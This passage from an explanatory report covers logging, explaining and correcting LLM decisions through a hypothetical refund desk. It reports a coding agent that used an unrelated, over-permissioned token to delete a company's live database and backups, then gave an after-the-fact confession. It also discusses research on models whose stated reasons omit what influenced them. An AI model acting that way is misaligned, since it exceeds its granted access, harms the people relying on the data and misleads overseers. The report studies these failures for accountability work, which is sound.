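Suppose the engineer runs the toaster oven case 20 times, and the model proposes $85 in 17 runs and $55 in three. The policy check would have sent the $55 proposals to an employee, so the customer's result may have depended partly on chance. With only 20 runs, the true share of $85 proposals could plausibly be between about 62% and 97%.

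These runs measure how stable the model's output is on this input today. They don't show why it proposed $85 in September. Even if all 20 runs had produced $85, the model could have been relying each time on the outdated order record or on the customer's demand for "my money back." The engineer could correct the order record and run the case again. The result would be evidence about the original cause, but not a record of it, because the test shows how the model responds now.

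### A history of judgments and changes

In *Workflow as Knowledge*, Quinto, Rozzi and Zanitti (2026) propose records that distinguish calculations from judgments. They use "derive" for a calculation that software can repeat exactly and "infer" for a model's judgment, which the software stores along with a snapshot of what the model received. Each record has a type, such as inference, approval or context snapshot, and links between records show their dependencies.

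Suppose the model judges from a photo that a kettle arrived cracked, and ordinary code then calculates the refund. The judgment is an inference, and the amount is a derivation that depends on it. If an employee later finds that the photo shows a different kettle, she adds a corrected judgment linked to the original, and software recalculates whatever depended on the original. The original judgment stays on record so that an auditor can still see what the retailer believed at the time.

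Quinto and colleagues haven't built this system. They examined 77 existing workflow files to refine their list of record types, but say this doesn't validate the idea. No one has tested whether typed records would help people investigate a decision faster than an ordinary log would.

Answering the auditor's question about who approved version 4 requires a longer history. In January 2026, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian proposed a single log covering a model's whole life, from its training data to its use in a product, in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*. Their example is an invented bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. Months later, the bank has to find out which model and prompt were in use, which customers could use them, and who approved the release. They argue that in many companies this information is spread across configuration files,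 software logs and email threads.

Their log has separate entries for human decisions. An approval lists the person responsible, the reason, the versions it covers and any conditions. A waiver records an exception to a rule and when the exception ends. Each entry carries the same identifiers as the technical events, so an auditor can check whether the approval came before or after the release. At the retailer, the decision record would show "refund rule, version 4," and this log would show that a particular manager had approved version 4 in August.

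Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source library for part of this design. It records training runs and requests to a model, lets a manager enter approvals from a command line, and checks the hash chain. They describe the extra work as modest but report no measurements of speed or storage, and no auditor has used the log in a study. The library's check can't detect entries missing from the end of the log unless someone has kept the latest hash elsewhere, which their wider design allows for. They add that such a log establishes the order of events but not their causes. If complaints rise the day after a prompt change, the bank still has to investigate whether the change was responsible.

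### Personal data, storage and access

Text takes up little storage. Shah and Kathrotia's records averaged 524 bytes, and most took less than 25 millionths of a second to write. They are small because they store hashes and pointers, with the full content kept elsewhere. If each of the retailer's 2,000 daily cases produces ten such records, they take up about 4 gigabytes a year. If each of the 500 daily refund requests includes a two-megabyte photo, the photos alone add about 365 gigabytes a year.

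Personal data is the more serious problem. The record contains the customer's message, which may mention her address or an illness. The retailer may later have to erase the message without breaking the hash chain. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a way to do this. The software encrypts the message and stores it beside the log entry, while the chain covers only a hash of the message and the decision. When the retention period ends, the software erases the encrypted message and adds an entry recording the erasure. The retailer can still verify the chain and prove that it refused $85 on September 14, but nobody can read the message again.

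Hashing an identifier doesn't always make it anonymous. For example, anyone can hash every possible phone number and look for a match. Shah and Kathrotia suggest keyed hashes for identifiers, because nobody can compute a keyed hash without the secret key.

Ojewale and colleagues prefer to log metadata, such as times and versions, instead of raw text. That protects customers, but an employee can't answer the toaster oven complaint from a hash of it. The retailer could keep full messages while complaints are likely, then keep only versions, amounts and results.

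The log also records how Alice works, including how long she spends on each case. A manager could use it to discipline her for slow reviews, which would encourage her to approve cases without reading them. Ojewale and colleagues warn against using such logs for surveillance of workers and want each access to the log to be recorded as well. An employee answering a complaint needs the whole record of one case, while an auditor checking the refund rule needs thousands of amounts and results but no names.

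### Logging duties in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires logs only for systems it classes as high-risk. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, which reproduces the law's text, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, notice substantial changes and monitor how the system operates. The Act leaves the exact data largely open, according to aai-institute's *record keeping*. For systems that identify people remotely by their physical traits, however, the logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result.

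*Article 19* of the EU AI Act requires companies that develop high-risk systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. *Article 26* sets the same minimum for organizations that use these systems. Other laws, particularly data protection laws, can change that period.

These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since July 27, 2026, set new dates:

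| High-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Used in an area listed in the Act's Annex III | December 2, 2027 |
| Part of a product covered by the safety laws in Annex I | August 2, 2028 |

A system already on the market before its compliance date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, whether or not their design changes.

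The areas in Annex III include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. A refund desk doesn't seem to fall under any of them, so the retailer probably has no logging duty under the Act. The Act would probably require logging for a similar feature that rejects job applicants.

Keeping records for six months may not be enough for a company that expects disputes. In the humanities case, 13 months passed between the cancellation letters and the ruling. Once a customer has complained, the retailer should exempt her record from routine deletion until the dispute is over.

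## Whether the reasons given are true and useful

Suppose a customer returns a kettle 43 days after buying it. The model proposes refusing the return, and the decision record gives the model's reason as "late return." If she complains, the retailer may answer that the recorded reason shows why the model decided as it did.

That argument holds only if the sentence describes what led the model to propose a refusal and omits nothing important, and if the proposal determined the outcome. The last condition is the easiest to check, and it isn't met in the toaster oven case. The model proposed a refund because of a "faulty item," but the refund rule blocked it because the total would have exceeded the price. If the software then prompts the model to explain why the customer got nothing, the model has to give a reason for a decision that the rule made.

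The reason a model gives may not describe what led to its proposal. A model writes its reasons as it writes everything else, by predicting what comes next. *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024) argues that these explanations therefore have no special status. If the model writes the decision first, the reason can't have influenced it, though it may still describe what did. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that asking for a reason can also change the decision. A company that asks for reasons only during an audit may therefore see slightly different decisions from those the model makes in normal use.

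Omissions are harder to notice. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) calls an explanation incomplete if it omits a factor that influenced the answer, and unsound if it cites one that didn't. In its hiring example, a model compares a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job. An explanation that mentions only their skills is incomplete if age or sex also affected the choice, even if what it says about their skills is true.

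### Plausible, valid and faithful

People can mean three things when they call a reason good. A reason is *plausible* if a reader would accept it. It is *valid* if the retailer's rules and the facts support the decision on that ground. It is *faithful* if it names what actually influenced the proposal.

"Late return" is a plausible reason for refusing a refund, and it is valid because the retailer allows 30 days for returns. It would still be unfaithful if the model had proposed the refusal because the customer's message was angry. A reason can also be faithful but invalid. If the model wrote "this customer has complained three times," that might be what influenced it, but no rule makes complaints a ground for refusing a refund. The retailer would most want to know about this kind of influence, but wouldn't find out about it if the model always cited a rule.

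The retailer can check validity against its own records. Faithfulness is harder to check because, as *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) explains, nobody has a true account of the model's reasoning to compare with the explanation. Researchers instead change the input and observe whether the output changes as the explanation suggests.

Early experiments tested whether a model's explanation mentioned a planted influence on its answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models prompts containing text that suggested a particular answer. According to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), the suggestion significantly shifted the models' answers, but their step-by-step reasoning never mentioned it. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) found similar omissions in models that write out long reasoning before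 they answer.

An explanation that omits a hint is incomplete, but the factors it does name may also have mattered. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) also cites a study in which reasoning models were much more faithful than other models, although that study tested only one kind of hint.

### Newer tests on recommendations and forecasts

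A planted hint can show whether a model leaves an influence out of its explanation, but not how well it explains ordinary decisions. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Necessary or Sufficient?* on a task from their own industry, finance. They gave models 100 invented client profiles, each with 18 facts such as age, goals and assets. For each profile, the model chose one of 13 financial advisors and named the three facts that it said had influenced it most.

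To test whether a fact was necessary, the researchers then changed it in the profile to a very different value and counted how often the model chose another advisor. To test whether it was sufficient, they kept its original value, replaced the other 17 facts with "unknown," and counted how often the choice stayed the same. They ran each edited profile three times.

When researchers changed the fact a model had named first, the model changed its choice in about 73% of runs, compared with about 70% when they changed the most influential fact it had not named. In 58% of cases, at least one unnamed fact had more influence than the weakest of the three named ones, whichever way the researchers measured influence.

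The models gave more accurate reasons in a second task, rating the risk of messages sent to a chatbot. A feature they hadn't named scored higher than one they had in 26% of cases on necessity and 9% on sufficiency. These rates were lower partly because each message had only three or four risky features to choose from. Still, the models cited attempts to bypass safety rules most often, while openly harmful requests had more influence on their ratings. A security team that relied on the stated reasons could therefore have worked on the wrong problem.

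Some of the mismatch may be chance, because with 15 unnamed facts and three runs for each, one fact can easily score high by luck. The eight "models" are five distinct models, with GPT-5.4 counted at four levels of reasoning effort. More effort seemed to help GPT-5.4 choose which facts to name. It left out a more sufficient fact in 76% of advisor cases without reasoning and in 40% at the highest level.

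Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, inferred what influenced language models' choices from many decisions at once. The language models chose between pairs of drugs, policies or software products, each described by four attributes rated low, medium or high. The researchers fitted a simple statistical model that gives each attribute a weight. It predicted 80% of the choices in new cases, so the decisions followed a pattern. But the attribute that a language model called most important matched the one with the greatest weighted effect in only 61% of cases. Some of the mismatches may come from errors in the statistical model, since it was wrong about one choice in five. The language models' reasons were at least sensible, because they almost never named an irrelevant attribute such as the thickness of a label's border.

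The most favorable evidence comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They asked 18 models to make yes-or-no judgments, such as whether an employee would soon leave or whether someone earned more than $50,000. A second model then predicted how the first would judge a similar person who differed in one or two facts. It made each prediction with and without the first model's explanation. The researchers calculated the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

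gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

Gains are measured as a share of the possible improvement, so an explanation that raises accuracy from 80% to 85% has a gain of 0.05 ÷ 0.20, or 25%. The measured gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanation was also more useful than one from another model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. This counts against the claim that a model's explanation of itself is no more useful than an outsider's.

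But between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. On the income task, this happened more often when the person's education or occupation changed, but not when their sex, race or age did. That is mildly reassuring for lending and hiring, although one set of census records can't rule out hidden bias elsewhere.

Results from medical tests have been less favorable. In *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), Afolabi and colleagues removed individual steps from models' reasoning about medical multiple-choice questions. Only about 10% of the steps affected the answer on their own, and removing steps improved answers about as often as it made them worse. The study was small, and a step can matter in combination with others. According to *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), which removes text from medical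 cases to see whether the answer changes, accurate and consistent answers are misleading signs of faithfulness. The retailer therefore can't infer from a 98% accuracy rate that 98% of the stated reasons are true.

A model's stated reasons seem to help engineers decide what to test, but they are weak evidence of why a particular decision was made, which is usually what a customer or a court asks about.

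### Fifty refusals for a late return

The retailer can run such a test itself. Suppose an engineer collects 50 refusals in which the model wrote that the return was late. She changes only the date, so that each return falls within 30 days, and runs the cases again. The model now approves 20 of them.

The other 30 reasons could still be true. If a kettle came back both late and without its base, the missing base would justify a refusal even after the date is corrected. But the model might also have ignored the date and cited lateness because it sounds like a proper reason.

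A second edit can separate these possibilities. The engineer restores the late date and removes every other problem, for example by stating that the base is included. The two edits together give four possible results:

| Only the date corrected | Late date kept, other problems removed | What the results suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | Refused | The late date decided the case |
| Approved | Approved | The date mattered only in combination with another problem |
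| Refused | Refused | The date and another problem were each enough |
| Refused | Approved | Another problem decided the case, and the date had no visible influence |

Suppose that 18 of the 30 are still refused after the second edit and 12 are approved. In those 12 cases, 24% of the original 50, "late return" seems to be an unfaithful reason. For the other 18, the engineer should correct the date and remove the other problems in the same edit. If the model still refuses, the cause is something she hasn't thought of, such as the customer's angry tone, and she should not count lateness as a cause of the refusal.

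A model may not repeat its decision, so she also needs to rerun the original cases unedited. *From Plausible to Actionable* notes that even removing a comma can change the result. These 50 cases are particularly likely to change because she selected them for having been refused once. If the model approves six of them unedited, about six of her 20 reversals might have happened without the new date. To judge a single case, she could run both versions ten times. If the model refuses the unedited version ten times and the version with the new date once, the date has a clear effect, but six refusals against five would not show one.

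Pawar and colleagues compared their edited runs with a single original decision, so they could have counted a random change as an effect of the edits, although they used the setting that makes a model's answers least random.

An edit can also change the answer merely by disturbing the text. Rastogi (2026) controlled for this in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, which used quiz questions with possible answers as the candidates. Each candidate had a short profile, and the model often rejected one on the grounds that its profile lacked a fact, such as a date of death. Rastogi added a sentence supplying that fact and asked again. In a separate run, he instead added an irrelevant sentence of about the same length.

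In the clearest result, from about 380 items, the model switched to the rejected candidate after the missing fact was added but not after the irrelevant sentence was added in 25 items. The reverse happened in seven. The stated reason seems to have had some influence, but in most items neither sentence made a difference. A second group of models didn't clearly repeat the result. The irrelevant sentence also had more effect when it was added to the rejected candidate than to one the model hadn't mentioned, so the position of an edit can matter regardless of its content.

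In about 32% of the specific rejections in this study, the model said a profile lacked something it contained. The retailer can detect such errors with a simple search. Rastogi also found that his software had misread 17% of the answers he could check, recording the option the model had just rejected as the one it chose. If he hadn't fixed this bug, he would have reported six significant effects instead of four.

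A company can build such checks into the product. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) describes a system that sorts alerts about possible money laundering and tests its explanations by changing or removing evidence. With the checks, the score for whether explanations responded to the removal of evidence rose from 0.57 to 0.76. When an explanation claimed that a particular change would reverse the decision, it was right 58% of the time, up from 41% without the checks, so about four in ten of these claims were still wrong.

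### Taking the reason from the rule

The retailer can avoid much of this problem if the model only extracts facts, such as the return date, and ordinary code decides the case. The reason given to the customer is then the rule the code applied: "We received the kettle 43 days after purchase, and our limit is 30."

This reason is faithful by design, because the code refused on that ground. The retailer can also run the rule again with another date to find exactly what would have changed the outcome. It doesn't need to repeat runs on the same facts, because they always give the same result.

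The extracted facts can still be wrong. A customer writes that she posted the kettle on "3/10," and the model records March 10 instead of October 3. The notice then correctly names the rule that the system applied, but the system applied it to the wrong date. If the model makes such a mistake in 1% of the 500 daily refund requests, five customers a day could get a false explanation. The notice should therefore state the extracted fact so that the customer can correct it.

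Hidden influences can also affect the extraction. If the model records "no visible damage" more often when a customer writes angrily, the reason given under the rule will look legitimate even though it reflects that bias. The engineer can test for this by keeping the photo the same and changing only the tone of the message.

Some cases fit no rule. A kettle may catch fire on day 31, or a customer may ask for an exception because she was in hospital. The code can report only that no rule permits a refund, which is true but doesn't address her request. An employee has to decide and write the reason. That reason may not be what actually led to the decision, either. Rastogi cites an experiment in which people chose between photographs of faces and were then handed the one they hadn't chosen. At most 26% noticed, and the rest gave reasons for choosing the photograph they had been handed.

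### When a true reason leads to another refusal

A reason can be valid and faithful but still useless to the person who receives it. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) gives the example of a family applying for public housing in the United States. Its assets are above the limit, and it owns a suitable home. Either fact alone rules the family out. A model explains that the assets are too high, which is true. The family brings its assets under the limit, applies again, and is refused because of the home.

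The paper states exactly when this happens. Let *R*₁, *R*₂ and so on be the smallest sets of facts that are each enough for a refusal, and let *C* be the facts cited in the notice that the person could change. Changing those facts can reverse the decision only if *C* contains at least one fact from every *R*. At the retailer, "late" and "missing base" are two separate sets, so a notice that cites only lateness can't help the person reverse the refusal. If two rules depend on the return date, correcting the date satisfies both.

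Arunkumar V turned seven real sets of rules into software, including rules for food assistance, student aid and access to computer systems. In six of them, when a person had at least two independent grounds for refusal, naming one correct ground was almost never enough. The figures weight every possible combination of facts equally, so they don't measure how often real applicants have this problem.

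The paper then tested explanations from 20 language models. When a refusal had several grounds, the most capable models cited enough facts to make a reversal possible in 92–99% of cases, compared with 23–70% for the smallest. With four or more independent grounds, the most capable models averaged 84%. Asking for every rule that applied raised the rate for 14 of the 15 open models, by 14 to 61 percentage points.

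These rates are optimistic because an explanation counts as useful if at least one change to the cited facts would work. When explanations from three small models had to include the exact change the person should make, following that advice succeeded in only 17–21% of cases.

Checking whether an explanation is correct doesn't show whether it is useful. Language models acting as judges rated 84–89% of the explanations highly for correctness, and those ratings barely distinguished useful explanations from useless ones. One strong judge did very well when asked whether acting on the explanation would work. But a company with its rules in code can run them instead, which is why Arunkumar V recommends building explanations from the rules themselves. Sometimes the truthful explanation is that no change will help, because the refusal is based on something the person can't alter.

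The same check is useful when a statistical score makes the decision and a language model only writes the notice. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) includes such a notice, written by Claude Sonnet 4.6. It tells an applicant that the estimated risk was 70%, above the 25% limit, mainly because of the requested 48-month term. It advises asking for a term closer to 18 months. The paper rates the notice as fully faithful to the score's main factors. But the notice doesn't show that an 18-month loan would bring the risk below 25%. The lender could check this by recalculating the score before sending the advice.

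### What the law requires

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, have long required US lenders to give applicants an explanation, usually called an adverse-action notice, when they refuse credit. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Circular 2023-03* (2023), the explanation must give specific reasons, include the principal ones, and accurately describe the factors "actually considered or scored." A plausible reason that a model invents after the decision would not meet this standard, even if it would have been a valid ground for refusal.

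In May 2025, the CFPB withdrew much of its guidance, including *Adverse Action Notification Requirements in Connection with Credit Decisions* (2022), which dealt with complex algorithms. The law firm Steptoe's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance on Immigrant Fair Lending* notes that many of the other withdrawn documents also interpreted this law. Withdrawing guidance doesn't repeal the law or the regulation, so the duty remains. The trade publication National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* reports that a new circular in May 2026 restated the duty for machine-learning models. A lender should confirm this with the CFPB before relying on it.

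Regulation B's official commentary advises that giving an applicant more than four reasons is unlikely to help. Arunkumar V points out that a notice can follow this advice and still leave the applicant facing another refusal if more than four grounds apply independently. A lender could list four reasons and add that there are others.

The main EU ruling concerns a mobile phone operator that refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, an Austrian court had already found that Dun & Bradstreet failed to give her the "meaningful information about the logic involved" that the GDPR requires. Another court, in Vienna, had to enforce that finding and asked the Court of Justice what the company must provide.

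In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a way that lets the person understand which of her data it used and how far different data would have changed the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, a court can examine the material privately, according to Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

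The ruling is final and applies across the EU, but only to automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. A company that applies rules in code can calculate how different data would have changed the result, but one that lets a language model decide could only estimate this, and would need tests like those on the 50 refusals to do so.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to a clear explanation of the part an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It applies to most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III when a significant decision relies on them. The list includes systems that assess credit but probably not those that handle refunds.

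It is unclear whether Article 86 already applies. The Act's original timetable set its start date as August 2, 2026. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, this year's delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in a later chapter. But the delayed provisions include those that define high-risk systems, which are postponed until December 2027 for Annex III. A company could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until then, so no one can yet claim the right. A bank that uses such a system would be safer preparing its explanations now.

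### What a reason does to the reviewer

Alice also reads the model's reasons, but she needs them to help her notice when a proposal is wrong, whereas customers want to know what they can do about a decision. A convincing reason could make mistakes harder to spot.

The title of a 2024 study by Si et al. sums up its result: *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong*. Arunkumar V cites it as evidence that readers rely too much on wrong explanations, and also cites work by Joshi et al. (2023) in which written reasons helped readers less than their accuracy would suggest. Explanations can therefore improve decisions on average, because the model is right more often than it is wrong, and still lead people to accept more wrong advice.

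People also follow biased advice. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites an experiment in which 528 people screened résumés with help from simulated language models that favored certain races. Participants followed even moderately biased advice up to 90% of the time. The experiment doesn't establish whether an explanation would have made them more or less careful.

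None of these studies tested refund desks, but the retailer can run its own experiment. It could plant 200 wrong refunds over 50 days, with the executor set to refuse them, and show the model's reason for a random half. Suppose reviewers approve 70 of the 100 wrong refunds shown with a reason and 45 of the 100 shown without one. Showing the reason would then raise approval of wrong refunds by about 25 percentage points, give or take 13. Hiding the reason could also slow Alice down or lead her to reject more good claims, so the retailer should measure the effect on correct refunds separately.

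Either way, a reason can't replace facts she can check, and the 120-character answers in the humanities grants case contained almost none.

### Two notices for one refusal

Suppose the software asks the model to explain the refused $85 refund for the toaster oven, and the model writes this:

> We're sorry, but we can't refund your toaster oven because we found no evidence that it is faulty. If you send us a photo of the fault, we'll be happy to look at your request again.

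This notice is polite, specific and plausible, but its reason is false. The refund rule does not depend on whether the oven was faulty. The advice is also useless, because if the customer photographs the oven and asks for $85 again, her request will fail for the same reason.

The retailer could instead fill in a prepared text from the decision record:

> On September 14 you asked us to refund the $85 you paid for your toaster oven. Our software blocked the refund because we had already refunded $30 on September 7 for the missing baking tray, and refunds on an order can't exceed its price. We have not decided whether the oven is faulty. You can still ask for up to $55 by replying to this email with the amount, and an employee will review your request. If you didn't receive the $30, or if anything else here is wrong, please tell us.

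The second notice gives the rule that applied and the facts behind it, so the customer can dispute a particular amount or date. It also states what the retailer hasn't decided, so she doesn't spend time proving that the oven is broken. It promises a review rather than a payment because the refund rule escalates any second refund on an order to an employee. The retailer can confirm this before sending the notice by running the rule with $55 in place of $85.

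## Correcting wrong decisions after they take effect

If an employee reviews the toaster oven case and agrees that the customer is owed $55, the retailer pays her and closes the case. Correction is harder when a wrong decision has already done harm, or when one fault has affected hundreds of cases. The retailer may then have to restore a system, compensate for the decision's effects and decide a person's case again, and doing one doesn't accomplish the others.

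For example, the feature wrongly locks a customer's account on Monday, and she misses a sale that ends that night. On Tuesday the retailer restores Monday morning's copy of the account database, which removes her lock along with every justified lock made on Monday. She has still missed the sale, so the retailer would have to compensate her by honoring the sale price. Nobody has checked whether a thief was using her account, so the feature may lock it again on Wednesday for the same reason.

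### The PocketOS deletion

According to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS on April 24, 2026. PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use to manage bookings and payments. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Crane, gives the most detailed account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which he posted about 30 hours after the deletion.

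The agent was working in a test environment when it ran into a credential that didn't match. It found another token in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to manage web domains, but it also allowed many other operations at Railway, the company that hosted the database. With one request, the agent deleted the storage volume that held the live data. The deletion took nine seconds and also erased the backups stored in that volume.

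The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars and the businesses had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the businesses rebuild the records from payment histories, calendars and emails. The backup also lacked the accounts of recent customers, though the payment company Stripe was still billing them.

Reports differ on how much data PocketOS lost, partly because Crane wrote before Railway had recovered anything. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), a machine-written summary, lists "significant data loss." Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says Railway recovered the database and the customer has all its data back. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire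 database gets their data* (2026) quotes an April 27 update from Crane confirming the recovery, and describes the recovery as apparently complete. Railway's account is therefore the most credible on this point, although Railway had an interest in reporting a full recovery and none of these reports describes an independent check.

Crane and Railway also disagree about the backups. Crane quotes Railway's documentation as saying that "wiping a volume deletes all backups." Abdelwahab says that the deletion made the backups look unavailable to the customer, and that Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site. He doesn't say which copy the recovered data came from. In both versions, a single request put the data and its recent backups out of the customer's reach. Backups offer little protection against a mistake if the key that can delete the data can also delete them.

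The token had too many permissions. Crane writes that every Railway token had full permissions, while Abdelwahab says that narrower ones existed but that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. A token limited to the test environment could not have deleted the live database. Railway's dashboard already delayed deletions by 48 hours, but its API did not. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that the API now has the same delay.

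Recovering the database on Monday restored the system but didn't fix every problem that had arisen since Friday. The recovered copy can't have included bookings taken over the weekend, so someone had to add them. If a rental office turned a customer away on Saturday because it couldn't find her booking, the recovery came too late to get her a car that day.

### Why the confession doesn't explain the deletion

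Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. The agent replied that it had guessed, without checking, that the deletion would affect only the test environment, and that it had violated every principle it was given. Crane presents this as proof of which safety rules failed.

Like other explanations that models write after acting, this text is weak evidence of what caused the deletion. A model asked what went wrong is likely to list broken rules, whatever the cause. One of the rules the agent quoted prohibits destructive commands in Git, the version-control program, but the agent had deleted a storage volume through Railway.

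An investigator can check some of the agent's confession against the log. The log should show whether the agent looked up which environment the volume belonged to or opened Railway's documentation first, but it can't show whether the agent "guessed." An engineer could test that explanation by recreating the situation in a test account and running it 20 times with the volume clearly labeled "production" and 20 times without the label. Even without knowing why the agent sent the request, PocketOS could reduce the damage next time with a narrower token, a delay before deletion or a separate backup.

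### Compensating in reverse order

Rolling back a database transaction can't undo a payment or an email, because both happen outside the database. In 1987, the computer scientists Garcia-Molina and Salem described a method called a saga for handling long tasks, which recent agent systems have adapted.

A saga divides the task into steps, *T*₁ to *T*ₙ, and gives each step a compensating step, *C*₁ to *C*ₙ. Each step takes effect as soon as it is finished. If a step fails, the software runs the compensating steps for the completed ones in reverse order. The task can therefore end in two ways:

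*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₙ  or  *T*₁, …, *T*ⱼ, *C*ⱼ, …, *C*₁

The software undoes the steps in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones. If the first step opens an account and the second adds $20 of store credit, the software has to remove the credit before it closes the account.

A refund at the support desk could be a saga with three steps:

| Step | Action | Compensating step |
|---|---|---|
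| 1 | Pay $60 to the customer's card | Cancel the payment, which is possible for one hour |
| 2 | Email her that the retailer has refunded $60 | Email a correction |
| 3 | Enter the refund in the retailer's ledger | Enter a reversal |

Suppose the third step, the ledger entry, fails because the accountants have closed the month. The ledger needs no reversal, so the software emails the correction and then cancels the payment. The books balance, but the customer with the cracked kettle has received two contradictory emails and no money. If the hour for cancelling the payment has passed, the cancellation fails too, the correction is false, and an employee has to sort out the case.

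The saga worked as designed, but undoing the refund was the wrong response because the ledger problem didn't affect whether the customer was owed $60. The software should keep the refund and retry the ledger entry, or ask an accountant to make it. It could also avoid most of the trouble by making a "pending" ledger entry first, then paying, and sending the email last. If the ledger rejects the entry, no money has moved. If the payment fails, the software cancels the pending entry and the customer never receives a false message.

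A saga's compensating steps also run only after a failure. If all three original steps succeed but the kettle was never cracked, the software won't compensate for anything until someone discovers the mistake.

### When the same request arrives twice

Retrying a step is safe only if the first attempt had no effect, and the software often can't detect whether it did. Suppose the executor requests a $60 refund and the payment provider pays it, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. If the executor tries again, the customer may get $120.

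*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites two tests of this problem, UndoBench and LIMBO. In UndoBench, simply retrying after a lost confirmation duplicated an external effect in 53% of trials. In LIMBO, leading models repeated a change that was still in progress, or that had reached them twice, in 56–74% of episodes.

An idempotency key can prevent a duplicate payment. The executor attaches this identifier to the request, and if the provider receives the same key again, it returns the first result instead of paying again. In LIMBO, putting a key on every change reduced the duplicate rate from 28% to 4%. The 28% is well below the range for leading models, so it presumably comes from different conditions.

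The retailer's own code should create one key for each refund decision and reuse it for every attempt to carry out that decision. A key computed from the request's text could change between attempts, because the model may give the reason as "arrived damaged" the first time and "faulty item" the second. The provider would then treat the second request as new. A key based on the order number would block the toaster oven customer's legitimate second refund, and a new key for each attempt would not block any duplicates.

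The software can also crash after paying the refund but before marking the ticket "refunded." An outbox solves this problem by storing each effect before it is sent. In one database transaction, the software marks the ticket "refund pending" and adds the $60 refund, with its key, to the outbox, so either both changes are saved or neither is. A separate program then sends each item in the outbox and marks it as sent.

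If that program crashes after sending the refund but before marking it as sent, it sends the refund again when it restarts, but the provider recognizes the key and does not pay it twice. Making a payment exactly once requires both the key and the outbox, which keeps the refund from getting lost.

Email is harder, because many mail systems don't recognize such keys. A second copy of "we have refunded $60" does little harm, but a second discount code might cost money. Chen and colleagues' Cordon system holds an agent's outgoing effects until it has checked them together. After a crash, it is designed to resend an effect that may already have gone out only if it has evidence that the first attempt failed. Otherwise it records the effect for an audit or compensation.

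### Restoring an agent can repeat a payment

A checkpoint is a saved copy of an agent's working state, which lets the agent continue after a crash. Suppose the software saves a checkpoint at 10:00, the agent refunds $60 at 10:01, and the server crashes at 10:02. The restored agent has the customer's complaint in its context but no record of the refund, so the model is likely to propose the refund again.

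*Safe to Resume?* (2026) explains that restoring a checkpoint doesn't generally restore the payment systems, mailboxes and databases that an agent has already changed. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, that study found five kinds of failure across five agent frameworks and demonstrated a double payment and unauthorized email forwarding.

The retailer's refund rule offers some protection because it would block a second full refund if the payment system already lists the first. An idempotency key also helps, but only if the software stores it outside the checkpoint. A restored agent that starts a new decision record could get a new key, and the provider would then pay again. The retailer therefore needs a separate list of completed actions, which its software checks before the agent resumes.

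Permissions can also become outdated during recovery. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) describes a system that lets an agent use each approved recovery plan only once. Before the plan runs, the software checks whether the data or permissions have changed since approval and rejects the plan if they have. It checks again before each step, much as the retailer repeats its policy check before releasing a held refund.

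A restored agent may also repeat its mistake. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 of its 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so a restored agent would probably have made the same mistake. Nobody reran the tasks to test these judgments. Still, restarting the support desk with the same wrong policy document would produce the same wrong refunds.

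### Four recovery systems

Several research systems, including SagaLLM, STRATUS and Cordon, try to combine these methods for agents. Kang and colleagues describe the first two as background to their own work. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents another system, which saves an agent's local state and records how to undo its changes to outside services.

| System | What it can reverse | What it depends on |
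|---|---|---|
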